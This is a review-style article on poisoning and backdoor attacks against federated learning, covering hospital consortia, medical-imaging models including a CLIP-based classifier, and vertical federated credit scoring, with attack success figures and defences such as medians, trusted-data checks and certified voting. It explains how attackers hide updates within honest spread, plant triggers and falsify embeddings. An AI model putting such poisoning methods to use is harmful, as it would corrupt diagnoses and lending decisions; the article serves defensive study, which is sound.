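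A hospital that loses influence doesn't always get a worse model. When all hospitals had equal weight, the median reduced Switzerland's influence but raised accuracy at the worst-served heart hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. When hospitals were weighted by size, Switzerland lost all its influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under weighted averaging. A hospital therefore cannot predict from its size how a rule will affect it. The consortium has to measure the result for each hospital, which means relying on the scores the hospitals report.

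### An attack that looks ordinary

The median is vulnerable to an update that stays within the normal spread of the honest ones. Suppose three honest hospitals send 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2. Their median is 1.0 and their average is 0.8. If a malicious fourth hospital sends 0.4, which looks plausible, the median and the average both drop to 0.7. The attacker has moved the median by 0.3 and the average by only 0.1, because the median depends on the middle values and the honest values are far apart there.

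Malkani found the same effect on heart disease. One attack kept its falsified updates within the range of the honest hospitals' updates, and on average it did the least damage of all the attacks tested. Under equal-weight averaging, the worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. It lost about 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median. Both defences therefore left that hospital far worse off than having no defence, which the average across hospitals would have hidden.

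The attacker in this test knows the honest hospitals' updates, which a real participant would have to estimate from changes in the joint model. Malkani also excludes this kind of attack from the attack damage figures because it uses the attacker's own honest update, which the matched run lacks. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the median's low attack damage doesn't cover the kind of attack the median handles worst. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that Krum and median-type rules cope well with crude attacks, but that attacks imitating the statistics of honest updates are hard to detect.

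Malkani's audit is a single-author preprint and needs independent confirmation. In its favour, the code and results are public, Malkani first reproduced FLamby's published baselines, and most settings followed rules fixed in advance, with two later amendments. But the models are simple. Two are linear models of patient records, and the third is a linear layer on top of an image network that does not change during training. The breast-cancer test data include only 32 deaths, one of them in Canada and two in Europe, so the results for individual regions are unreliable.

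*FedSECA* (Benjamin, Yaqub and Nandakumar, 2025) partly addresses the concern about simple models by training full image networks on the same six skin-lesion centres. Two centres, neither of them the largest, were hostile. Performance was measured by F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Without an attack, plain averaging and centred clipping both scored 0.77, which supports Malkani's finding that clipping barely lowers performance. But Krum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping each fell below 0.1 under at least one of seven attacks.

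The new method in *FedSECA* combines a vote on the direction of each parameter's change with several limits on the size of that change. Its score never fell below 0.45, but it was only 0.51 when nobody attacked, so a consortium would give up about a third of the model's performance in normal use in exchange for protection against attacks.

### Why different patients make the problem harder

These failures are only partly the fault of particular rules. Different patient populations put a limit on what any rule can achieve.

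Karimireddy and colleagues show that differences between honest participants are enough to make a rule for combining their updates go wrong. If six of eleven honest hospitals send +1 and five send −1, the average is close to zero, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1, which leaves out nearly half the hospitals. In an experiment with 20 honest participants, some handwritten digits were much rarer than others and the participants held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy but the median reached only 80.4%, because the model trained with the median had learned only the two or three most common digits. A medical model trained this way could fail to learn rare diseases. Centred clipping matched the plain average.

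Attackers can exploit this by copying an honest participant. When five of 25 participants did so, accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, but stayed at 92.7% with the plain average.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turned the difficulty into an exact limit. They measure how much the honest hospitals disagree by comparing their gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a model's error rises fastest, so training moves the model the opposite way. Let H be the set of honest hospitals, L_i(θ) the error of model θ on hospital i's patients, and L_H(θ) the average error over the honest hospitals. The assumption is that, for every model θ,

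$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2\;\le\; G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The left side is the average squared disagreement about how to change the model. G limits the disagreement that remains at the best compromise, where the average gradient is zero. B limits how fast disagreement grows as the model gets further from that compromise. Earlier theory set B to zero, which rules out even simple problems such as fitting a straight line.

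Allouah and colleagues prove that, when G is above zero, no algorithm can guarantee an error within ε of the best possible for the honest hospitals unless

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

Here μ describes how sharply the average error rises as the model moves away from the best one. The first condition limits the fraction of attackers. If B is zero, it is the familiar requirement of an honest majority. As B grows, the tolerable fraction shrinks:

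| Federation | Fraction hostile | Largest disagreement that leaves any guarantee possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals, 1 hostile | 1/4 | B² below 2 |
| 6 hospitals, 1 hostile | 1/6 | B² below 4 |
| 6 hospitals, 2 hostile | 1/3 | B² below 1 |

The second condition sets a minimum error that more training cannot remove, even when the fraction of hostile participants is tolerable. If B² is 1 and one participant is hostile, the factor multiplying G² (apart from μ) is 1 for four hospitals, 1/3 for six and 1/47 for fifty. A small federation with varied patients is therefore more likely to exceed the tolerable fraction, and has a larger minimum error if it doesn't.

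The proof uses two cases that the coordinator cannot tell apart. Suppose that f hospitals favour one model, another f favour a very different one, and the rest have only a weak preference. Either the first group is attacking, or it is honest but has unusual patients and the second group is attacking. The coordinator receives the same updates in both cases, but the best model for the honest hospitals differs, so any model it chooses will be wrong in at least one case. The more the honest hospitals can differ, the further apart the two best models can be.

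Allouah and colleagues also tested four robust rules on an extreme division of the digit data, with each participant holding images of only one digit. All four rules failed once more than a quarter of the participants were hostile. One hospital in four is at that threshold, though real hospitals' patients overlap far more than single digits do. Malkani's audit doesn't estimate B for the clinical federations, so it is unclear how close they are to the limit. The theorem also describes the worst case, and a given attack on a given model may do much less harm.

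A model can avoid the minimum error if it is flexible enough to fit every honest hospital's data at once. G is then zero, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the best model despite some attackers, provided that B is also small enough. They argue that large neural networks usually fit their training data this well. But a good common fit may be harder to achieve if hospitals label similar cases differently. The full networks that Benjamin and colleagues trained still collapsed.

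Another approach is to reduce the differences between updates before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the coordinator randomly groups the updates and averages each group. Groups of two raised the median's accuracy in the copying experiment from 64.3% to 78.6%. But a single attacker corrupts its whole group's average, so pairing six hospitals turns one bad update in six into one in three. The method is unusable with four hospitals, because one of the two groups would be bad. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences at all, so an attacker can wait for a round in which that happens.

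Newer methods face the same limits. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) let the coordinator learn each participant's weight along with the model. They name hospitals and financial institutions as the intended users. Their guarantee requires at least 2f + 2 participants when f are malicious, which four hospitals with one attacker satisfy. However, the error bound grows as the honest participants' data differ more, and each step needs two exchanges with every hospital. The main comparison with older rules used 200 simulated participants.

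### Checking updates against trusted data

A coordinator with some reliable data of its own can judge an update by its effect on the model instead of assuming that the majority is right. In *FLTrust* (2020), the coordinator collects a small clean dataset, trains on it in every round, and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own. The paper reports that, on six datasets, the method withstood a large fraction of malicious participants and produced models as good as those from plain averaging without an attack.

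In *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026), the coordinator applies each update separately to the current model and measures the model's error on the trusted records before and after. An update that reduces the error gets weight in proportion to the improvement, and one that increases it gets none in that round. The weights also depend on earlier rounds, so an honest hospital doesn't lose all its influence after one bad update. In theory, the method needs only one honest participant.

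They tested the method on electrocardiograms from five hospitals, with 10,000 to 20,000 records each. The trusted data were just 100 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection that none of the five had supplied. These are the F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm:

| Method | No attack | 2 hostile, updates within the normal spread | 3 hostile, wrong labels | 3 hostile, random updates |
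|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

This is the most encouraging result for a federation of this size, and it comes from real hospital records and a neural network. But Molodtsov and colleagues both designed the winning method and ran the comparison. FLTrust's failure in two of the three attacks also conflicts with what FLTrust's designers reported, so either result may depend heavily on the data and settings. The attacks aimed to ruin the whole model, and an update carrying a backdoor could still pass the trial.

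Whether a medical consortium could find such a dataset depends on the disease. Electrocardiograms are common and look broadly alike across hospitals, so 100 public recordings were enough. Even the FeTS federation, which studied a rare tumour, had an older public dataset. Finding a dataset is harder for rare conditions within a common category. Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera (2025), in *Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings*, propose a method that doesn't rely on self-reported record counts, so participants can't cheat by misreporting them. But the coordinator needs trusted examples of every class, and several of the skin-lesion centres have no images of some rare types.

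The trusted records must also resemble the patients of every honest hospital. If they came from a large American hospital, an update from the small Swiss hospital might fail the trial because its patients differ, and the consortium would again discount its most unusual member. Molodtsov and colleagues' guarantee includes an error term for such differences, and a larger trusted dataset does not remove that term. They reject the remedy of taking a representative sample from every participant as unrealistic and contrary to the purpose of federated learning.

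That remedy may be less far-fetched for a handful of hospitals than for millions of phones. Each hospital could seek permission to give the coordinator about 100 records, far fewer than the hospital trains on. A hostile hospital could falsify these records too, but the coordinator could inspect them and have independent doctors check the labels, which it can't do with the hospital's private training data.

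## Hidden backdoors in shared medical-imaging models

The coordinator could use a hundred verified records to check whether an update makes the model worse for ordinary patients, but this check would miss a backdoor because none of the records would contain the trigger, the pattern that activates it. The trigger could be a small bright square in one corner of a scan. The model would label any scan with the square as healthy and classify other scans correctly.

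### How a backdoor survives averaging

To plant a backdoor, a malicious hospital adds the trigger to some of its own training images and changes their labels to the answer it wants. The model then learns to connect the trigger with that answer, just as it learns to connect a real sign of disease with a diagnosis.

Averaging the hospitals' updates dilutes one hospital's influence on the model but may not remove it. Suppose four hospitals have equal weight, and one parameter affects the model's answer only when the trigger is present. The three honest hospitals have no images with the trigger, so their training doesn't change the parameter, and they each send an update of 0 for it. The malicious hospital sends 0.4, so the parameter rises by the average, 0.1. After ten such rounds it has risen by 1.0, because no honest update reduced it. If the parameter had also affected ordinary scans, the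 honest hospitals' training would have started to correct it once it caused errors.

A median would return 0 in this example and block the backdoor. It is less reliable in real networks, because the same parameters are usually used for both marked and unmarked images, and an attacker can hide a harmful change within the normal spread of honest participants' updates.

Honest participants' updates to the shared parameters can also gradually weaken a backdoor. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, measured this in a large federation where only 100 of 20,000 contributions were malicious, all of them in the first 500 rounds. By the end of training, an older type of backdoor still worked on about 20% of inputs with the trigger, while one designed to withstand later honest updates worked on 60%. A hostile hospital has an easier task because it joins every round and can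 renew the backdoor until training stops.

Wen and colleagues point out that backdoors tied to rare inputs succeed more often, since other participants' data have little influence on the model's output for those inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant in which several colluding participants each train on a different fragment of the trigger, so no single participant's records would contain all of it. Only the complete pattern fully activates the backdoor.

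### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers measure a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. Researchers normally exclude images that belong to that class from the second measure, because a correct answer would otherwise count as a successful attack.

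Suppose a test set has 600 healthy scans and 400 scans with tumours, and the attacker wants tumours called healthy. The model classifies 930 of the 1,000 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. A researcher who knows the trigger then adds it to the 400 tumour scans, and the model calls 380 of them healthy, so the attack success rate is 95%. A hospital that doesn't know the trigger can measure only the clean accuracy, which would seem normal.

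An effective backdoor combines a high attack success rate with a clean accuracy close to that of an honestly trained model. The success rate alone is not enough to judge a backdoor, because a broken model that called every scan healthy would have a success rate of 100%, but nobody would use it because its clean accuracy would be 60%.

### A backdoor test on five simulated hospitals

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in a model based on CLIP, a vision-language model that connects images with written descriptions. CLIP had already been trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Five simulated hospitals kept its image-reading part fixed and trained only the final part, which assigns a diagnosis or tissue type. Each hospital had mostly images of one class, and training lasted 50 rounds.

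They used three sets of images from MedMNIST, a public benchmark. PathMNIST shows bowel tissue under a microscope, OrganAMNIST shows organs in CT scans and TissueMNIST shows kidney cells. They also compared four training methods:

- FedAvg averages everything that the hospitals train.
- FedProx does the same, but adds a penalty during local training that keeps each hospital's model close to the joint one.
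- FedBN lets each hospital keep its own normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network to suit local images.
- FedPer is a personalised method in which each hospital keeps its own final classifier and shares the rest.

The table shows the results, in per cent, for the strongest of three attack settings. Each arrow goes from accuracy without an attack to clean accuracy after the attack.

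| Method | OrganAMNIST accuracy | Attack success | PathMNIST accuracy | Attack success | TissueMNIST accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1 → 33.2 | 70.8 | 84.7 → 18.7 | 99.9 | 59.0 → 32.1 | 100.0 |
| FedProx | 76.1 → 60.7 | 45.7 | 75.5 → 76.1 | 53.6 | 46.0 → 43.8 | 100.0 |
| FedBN | 72.9 → 44.7 | 47.9 | 72.9 → 41.5 | 61.0 | 41.7 → 41.3 | 99.7 |
| FedPer | 40.8 → 32.7 | 0.0 | 75.8 → 83.0 | 11.4 | 46.0 → 32.1 | 100.0 |

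The attacks on FedAvg had success rates of 99.93% on PathMNIST and 100% on TissueMNIST, but the backdoors were not hidden. Clean accuracy on PathMNIST fell from 84.74% to 18.69%, which any hospital would notice. On TissueMNIST, FedAvg and FedPer both ended with a clean accuracy of exactly 32.07% and a success rate of 100% in every attack setting tested. Both models may have started giving every image the same label, which would explain the identical figures.

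The result for FedProx on PathMNIST is more worrying, even though the attack succeeded on only 53.6% of images. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at about 76%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. FedProx and FedBN also kept their accuracy on TissueMNIST, where the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. However, both models misclassified more than half the images even before the attack, so a hospital would have had little reason to use them.

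The methods differ partly in how much of the model a malicious hospital can influence. Under FedAvg, each hospital shares every part of the model it trains. FedProx adds a penalty that limits how far corrupted records can move a hospital's model, which may explain why accuracy held up better under FedProx. A hospital that falsified its update directly could ignore the penalty.

The attack never succeeded against FedPer on OrganAMNIST but had a 100% success rate on TissueMNIST. The OrganAMNIST result seems to strongly support personalised training, because a malicious hospital has almost no way to pass on a backdoor if each hospital keeps its own classifier and the image-reading part never changes. But that reasoning can't explain the TissueMNIST result, and Fime and colleagues do not resolve the conflict. FedPer was also much less accurate than FedAvg on OrganAMNIST, reaching 40.8% without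 any attack, compared with 90.1%.

The study leaves out details that a consortium would need to judge its own risk. Its general threat model gives the attacker access to one hospital, which would be one participant in five, but it doesn't confirm that this share applied in the backdoor test. It labels the attacks weak, medium and strong without describing the trigger or saying how many images carried it. It also doesn't report how often an honestly trained model would have put the marked images in the target class by mistake. Its two defences correct suspicious images while the model is in use, but the researchers tested them only against images altered at that stage, not against the backdoor.

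### Noise in one hospital's training scans

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder attack on a more realistic medical task. The model turns an MRI scan of the brain into a synthetic CT scan for planning radiotherapy, which spares the patient a separate CT scan and its radiation. Four centres with 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients trained the model together for 20 rounds. A fifth centre, with 23 patients, provided only test cases.

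The researchers corrupted one centre's MRI and CT images by blending them with random noise. A 10% noise level left the images mostly intact, and a 100% level replaced them completely. Each of the four centres took a turn as the attacker. The researchers measured the average error in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which water is 0 and air about −1,000.

At the fifth centre, the error without an attack was 107.1 HU with averaging and 108.6 HU with the coordinate-wise median. These are its errors under attack, in HU:

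| Attacking centre | Averaging, 10% noise | Averaging, 50% | Averaging, 100% | Median, 10% noise | Median, 50% | Median, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 15 patients | 110.9 | 121.6 | 192.3 | 110.6 | 115.5 | 115.2 |
| B, 14 patients | 103.5 | 117.3 | 222.8 | 108.2 | 114.7 | 111.4 |
| C, 21 patients | 119.0 | 180.4 | 623.7 | 108.9 | 119.3 | 124.3 |
| D, 29 patients | 120.5 | 207.0 | 787.0 | 108.5 | 113.6 | 130.6 |

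When centre D trained on pure noise, averaging produced more than seven times the normal error. Taking the median instead limited the increase to about a fifth. Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater damage from centres C and D to their larger shares of the data.

The median did not protect all centres equally. With centre D attacking at 100%, the error at centre C rose from 98.1 to 126.6 HU, which the researchers consider potentially important for treatment. Some of that increase may come from losing the honest data of D, the largest centre. Without matched runs that leave out the attacker, like those in Malkani's audit, the experiment cannot separate the effect of this loss from that of the attack.

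At 10% noise, the median helped clearly when C or D attacked but made little difference when A or B did. Raggio and colleagues suggest that noise this low may look like normal variation between scanners. They warn that an attacker could deliberately use low noise, and that routine checks might miss the effect because they mainly assess whether the anatomy looks plausible. A radiotherapy dose calculation, however, depends on the exact value at each point in the scan.

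Even subtle noise makes the synthetic scans worse for patients in general, so a careful comparison with real CT scans can reveal it. A backdoor doesn't affect that comparison until someone supplies the trigger, so the median's success against noise is little evidence that it protects a consortium against backdoors.

### Who could put a trigger in a scan

In a backdoor attack on a medical-imaging model, the attacker must corrupt the training, and someone must later get the trigger into a patient's scan before the model processes it. Benchmarks don't test this second step because researchers add the trigger to the test images themselves.

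The usual benchmarks also make the trigger easier to preserve. MedMNIST is a lightweight collection of standardised images, which Fime and colleagues resized to 224 by 224 pixels. In the MRI study, one centre had CT slices of 512 by 512 pixels, with hundreds of slices per scan. Every centre also cropped or resized its scans and blanked out everything outside the patient's body, which would erase a square in the corner. But a malicious participant knows how the consortium prepares its images and could choose a trigger that survives.

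Some defences proposed for medicine have not been tested on images. In *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026) warn that backdoors are especially dangerous in healthcare, but they tested their framework on breast-cancer data with models designed for tabular data.

An employee in the imaging department, an intruder in the image archive, or a supplier whose software processes the images could add a trigger to a stored scan. A patient might also carry a physical trigger into the scanner, such as a small metal object, if the attacker had trained the model to respond to it. The trigger could also be a feature that some scans already have, such as a particular implant or the image texture of one make of scanner. Then nobody would need to alter a scan, but the model would fail for every patient who had that implant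 or was scanned on that make of machine, and complaints might eventually reveal the pattern.

A motive for planting a backdoor is harder to find. Someone who can alter a scan in the archive can often do as much harm by swapping two patients' files or editing the report, which doesn't require corrupting a model months earlier. A backdoor would be more useful to someone who can influence only the image, such as a patient who wants a false diagnosis to support an insurance claim. A supplier might also want a shared model to perform badly on a competitor's scanner. These are possibilities rather than known cases, and a radiologist who reads the scan independently could still catch the error.

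Targeted backdoors seem less likely in diagnostic imaging than in systems where the attacker supplies the input, such as fraud detection. Someone making a fraudulent payment chooses many of its details and profits directly if the model approves it. For hospitals, a natural trigger, meaning a feature that already occurs in some scans, is probably the more serious concern, because the attacker doesn't need access to the patient's scan and many people could be affected.

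### Separate models and a vote

Even without knowing a backdoor's trigger, a consortium can limit its effect by training several models, each with a different group of hospitals. Each model classifies a new scan, and the consortium uses the most common answer. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) introduced a version in which random, overlapping groups of participants train the models. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended it to groups that do not overlap.

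If six hospitals are split into three pairs that each train a model, one malicious hospital can spoil only its own pair's model. The other two models learned nothing from the attacker. If they agree on a diagnosis, they outvote the spoiled model, whatever the attacker did in training and whatever mark appears on the scan.

Cao and colleagues calculate how many malicious participants each prediction can withstand. Let n_y be the number of votes for the winning answer and n_z the number for the runner-up when everyone is honest. The prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious participants is at most

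$$m^*=\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_z-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. The formula divides by two because one attacker can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two.

With three pairs, a vote of 3–0 gives m* = 1, so one malicious hospital cannot change the result. A vote of 2–1 gives m* = 0, because the attacker might belong to one of the two pairs in the majority. In use, the hospitals see only the votes from models that may already be corrupted. If those votes are unanimous, at least two untampered models support the answer. If they split 2–1, nobody can tell whether the attacker's model is in the majority, and a hospital could reasonably send the scan to a doctor. An attacker could exploit that policy by making its model disagree constantly, but this would waste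 doctors' time rather than silently change diagnoses, and it would soon attract attention.

An answer that is guaranteed not to change can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases where the vote is right and a given number of attackers cannot change its answer. Suppose all three models are right on 70 of 100 scans, only two are right on another 15, and the vote is wrong on the rest. Ordinary accuracy is 85%, but certified accuracy with one attacker is 70%.

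Overlapping groups make it possible to certify some votes that are not unanimous. Six hospitals can form 15 pairs, and each hospital belongs to five of them, so the consortium would have to train 15 models. Under the condition Cao and colleagues derive, the winning answer must lead by more than ten votes to withstand one attacker, so a 13–2 vote is enough but a 12–3 vote is not. Larger groups would not help. With groups of three, the malicious hospital would belong to half of the 20 possible groups, so even a unanimous vote would have no guarantee.

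### The price of the guarantee

The published results come from much larger federations. Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated participants, 100 of them malicious, into 500 groups. Certified accuracy was 81% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The groups averaged two members, like the hospital pairs, but the attackers could spoil at most 100 of the 500 models, while a single malicious hospital spoils one of three.

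Splitting the hospitals also gives each model less data. With three equal pairs, each model learns from a third of the records, and each hospital's patients are missing from the training data of two of the three models. Malkani found that leaving a hospital out of training could sharply lower accuracy on its own patients, so if a hospital's patients are unusual, the models might rarely agree on the right diagnosis for them.

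Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, studied how to form the groups when participants' data differ. They simulated 100 participants of five types, and each type had images of only two of the ten digits. They normally formed 20 groups. These are the results on MNIST when each participant had 50 training images:

| How the groups were formed | Certified accuracy with no attacker | Most attackers with certified accuracy above 80% |
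|---|---|---|
| At random | 89.7% | 2 |
| Similar participants together | 26.7% | None |
| Different participants together | 90.2% | 5 |

Grouping similar participants failed because no model learned to tell all ten digits apart. Mixing different types gave every model a chance to learn all ten, and the votes became less divided. For hospitals, this suggests grouping institutions that have different patients or equipment. But the coordinator must first find out which institutions differ. Nakada and colleagues infer this from one early round of updates, and acknowledge that a malicious participant could falsify its update to influence which group it joins.

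The experiments also included real backdoor attacks on the same kind of federation. When the 100 participants trained a single joint model, one to three attackers could make the backdoor succeed nearly 100% of the time. Voting among mixed groups withstood many more attackers. With eight attackers, the backdoor's success rate on digits was about 50% lower than with random groups. Once ten attackers had each entered a different group, they controlled half of the 20 models, and the advantage over random groups disappeared in some tests. In a federation with three pairs, two attackers in different pairs would control a majority of the models.

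Training in pairs also carries a privacy risk that these simulations do not measure. Each hospital can work out its partner's update from their average, and that update may reveal facts about patients. Groups of three would hide individual updates better, but six hospitals would then have only two models, and one attacker could turn any agreement between them into a tie.

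## Credit scores built from several firms' data

Hospitals can train separate models and let them vote because each hospital's records are complete in themselves, but that doesn't work for firms that hold different facts about the same people. A phone company sees how promptly a customer pays bills and an online shop sees what the customer buys, but only the lender sees whether the customer repaid a loan. *FSL-BDP* (2026), which proposes a way to train credit-risk models jointly, says that banks, e-commerce platforms and telecom providers often hold complementary data of this kind.

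Vertical federated learning combines these facts without copying them into one place. The lender is called the active party because it holds the outcomes to be predicted. The phone company and the shop are called passive parties, or suppliers, because they contribute facts about borrowers but no outcomes.

### From matched records to a live decision

The lender first decides what to predict and negotiates terms with the suppliers. Training then goes through the following steps, as described by Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*:

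1. The firms find the customers they have in common, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection that keeps the other customers hidden.
2. The lender picks a batch of past borrowers and sends their record numbers to the suppliers.
3. Each supplier runs its facts about each borrower through its own part of the model, called the bottom model. It sends the lender the result, a list of numbers called an embedding.
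4. The lender joins the embeddings and feeds them into its own part, called the top model, which predicts whether the borrower will default.
5. The lender compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the top model. It sends each supplier a gradient, which tells the supplier how changes in its embedding would affect the error.
6. Each supplier uses the gradient to adjust its bottom model, and the next batch begins.

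With two suppliers, the complete model is

$$p = g\big(\varphi;\; f_1(\theta_1; x_1)\oplus f_2(\theta_2; x_2)\big)$$

where x₁ and x₂ are the two suppliers' facts about one person, f₁ and f₂ are their bottom models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, g is the lender's top model with parameters φ, and ⊕ means joining the two lists. The result p is the predicted probability of default. No firm holds the whole formula.

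Suppose each embedding is a single number. The phone company multiplies the number of late bills in the past year by 0.5, so it sends e₁ = 1.0 for a borrower with two late bills. The shop sends e₂ = 0.5. The lender computes a score and turns it into a probability:

s = 1.5e₁ + 1.0e₂ − 2 = 0, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) = 50%

This borrower repaid, so the outcome y is 0. With the usual error measure for such models, the gradient for the score is p − y = 0.5. The lender multiplies this by each embedding's weight and sends 0.75 to the phone company and 0.5 to the shop. The phone company multiplies its gradient by 2, the number of late bills, to get 1.5, and lowers its multiplier by a tenth of that, from 0.5 to 0.35. It would now send 0.7 for the same borrower, and the predicted risk would fall to about 39% if nothing else changed.

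After training, the lender still has only the top model, so it cannot score an applicant without its suppliers. When someone applies for a loan, the lender sends the record number to both suppliers, and each returns a new embedding. By contrast, a hospital that helped train a diagnostic model by federated averaging can use the finished model on its own.

### Why a lender can't outvote a bad supplier

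A supplier that wants an applicant to get a loan can wait until the application arrives and then send a false value. In the example, the phone company could send −3 instead of 1.0, which would lower the score to −6 and the predicted risk from 50% to about 0.25%. Getting a high-risk borrower classified as low-risk is a realistic motive for an attack, according to *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

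A lender could reject −3 as implausible, because the phone company's embeddings are never negative when it reports honestly. But the company could send 0, the correct value for a customer who has never paid late. The predicted risk would be 18%, and a lender that accepts anyone below 20% would approve the loan. This is ordinary false reporting and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A lender that buys a conventional report can read "no late bills" and ask for proof, but an embedding in a real system is a list of numbers with no plain meaning.

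The robust rules for hospitals compare several updates to the same parameter, for example by taking their median. That isn't possible here, because only the phone company supplies data on phone bills. Zhao and colleagues point out that the lender sees every supplier's embeddings and could check whether they are consistent with one another. This should catch crude manipulation, but it works least well for the most valuable suppliers, whose facts can't be predicted from the other suppliers' data.

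Removing a suspect is also harder. Hospitals can continue training with one fewer participant, but a top model built for two embeddings can't run on one. Zhao and colleagues say that excluding a supplier typically means rebuilding the whole system, so they prefer defences that reduce the harm over those that only detect it. A lender could prepare by training one spare model per supplier, each without that supplier's data. The spare models would be less accurate, but the lender could keep lending during an investigation. It could also use them to identify approvals that depend entirely on one supplier and ask those applicants for documents.

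### Claims of near-perfect attacks

Several research groups report that one supplier can control the model's answers almost completely. In two-party tests, the attack in *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) made the model give the attacker's chosen answer on over 99% of test cases in four datasets, and on 85% in a harder image dataset with 100 classes.

One of the four datasets resembles a credit application. It uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker wanted the model to answer yes, which was harder to achieve because yes was the rarer answer. The attacker held half the facts about each person and needed to know the true answer for only one person in the training data to start. It first trained its bottom model on its own records so that the top model would rely on it. Then, during training, it replaced its embeddings for some high earners with one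 special embedding and used the returned gradients to improve it.

A supplier can also behave honestly throughout training and attack only when the model is making live decisions. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack by a supplier assumed to know one example of each outcome. The supplier keeps its own embeddings from training, sorts them by likely outcome, and later sends an exaggerated version of a typical embedding for the outcome it wants. With four suppliers and image data, the attack succeeded in 85 to 94% of manipulated cases, while three older backdoor attacks never exceeded 12%. The attack weakened as honest suppliers joined. On one image collection, its success rate fell from 100% with a single supplier to 54% with 32, but a credit model is unlikely to have that many.

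On Criteo, a two-class table of advertising records, the new attack succeeded every time and the older ones 99.9% of the time. Some of these successes might have happened without an attack, because the models may have favoured the target class anyway. In the runs with the older attacks, the models correctly classified at least 99.7% of training records in the target class, but only about 77.5% of test records overall.

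### What BVBench found

Zhao and colleagues argue that results like these give a false picture of the risk. Their benchmark, BVBench, runs nine published backdoor attacks and eight defences under the same conditions. Most earlier tests cut ordinary photographs into pieces and divided the pieces of each one among imaginary firms. BVBench adds five datasets that are naturally divided between parties, such as readings from different sensors, but none contains credit records.

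The benchmark scores attacks differently from most earlier work. For each true class, it takes the share of cases that the model puts in the attacker's target class, then averages these shares over all classes, including the target class itself. An attack with no effect therefore doesn't score zero. For example, if a two-class model is right 78% of the time on each class, then without any attack it puts 78% of target-class cases and 22% of the others in the target class, an average of 50%. Averaged over every possible target, an attack with no effect scores exactly one divided by the number of classes.

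| Dataset | Parties | Classes | Score of a useless attack | Average of the nine attacks | Attacks above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 25.0% | 37.3% | 1 |
| KUHAR, movement sensors | 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 20.5% | 0 |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | 3 | 5 | 20.0% | 49.5% | 1 |
| Vehicle, sensor readings | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 73.7% | 4 |
| NUSWIDE, features of web images | 5 | 2 | 50.0% | 82.8% | 5 |

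The first three rows support Zhao and colleagues' scepticism. Some attacks also damaged the model so badly that a lender would notice. On the movement data, one lowered the model's F1 score, averaged over the classes, from 62.9 to 12.4. Other attacks were erratic. One on the vehicle data fell from complete success to complete failure within two consecutive passes through the data, then recovered two passes later.

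But a credit model usually predicts one of two outcomes from a table of facts, and the results on NUSWIDE, the closest match in form, suggest the opposite. Five of the nine attacks scored above 94%, and all nine left the model's normal F1 score within half a point of its original value, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed them. Zhao and colleagues also found that almost all the attacks on the satellite images worked best when they targeted the most common class. Most borrowers repay, so a corrupt supplier would usually be aiming for the easier class.

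Collusion makes these attacks more effective. On NUSWIDE, attacks succeeded more often when two suppliers aimed for the same answer, but interfered with each other when the suppliers wanted different ones. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack for cooperating suppliers that does not use the gradients from the active party, and report a success rate 30% higher than earlier methods. They tested it on image data and designed it for large networks of devices. If both suppliers of a lender like the one above colluded, the lender would have no embedding from an honest supplier.

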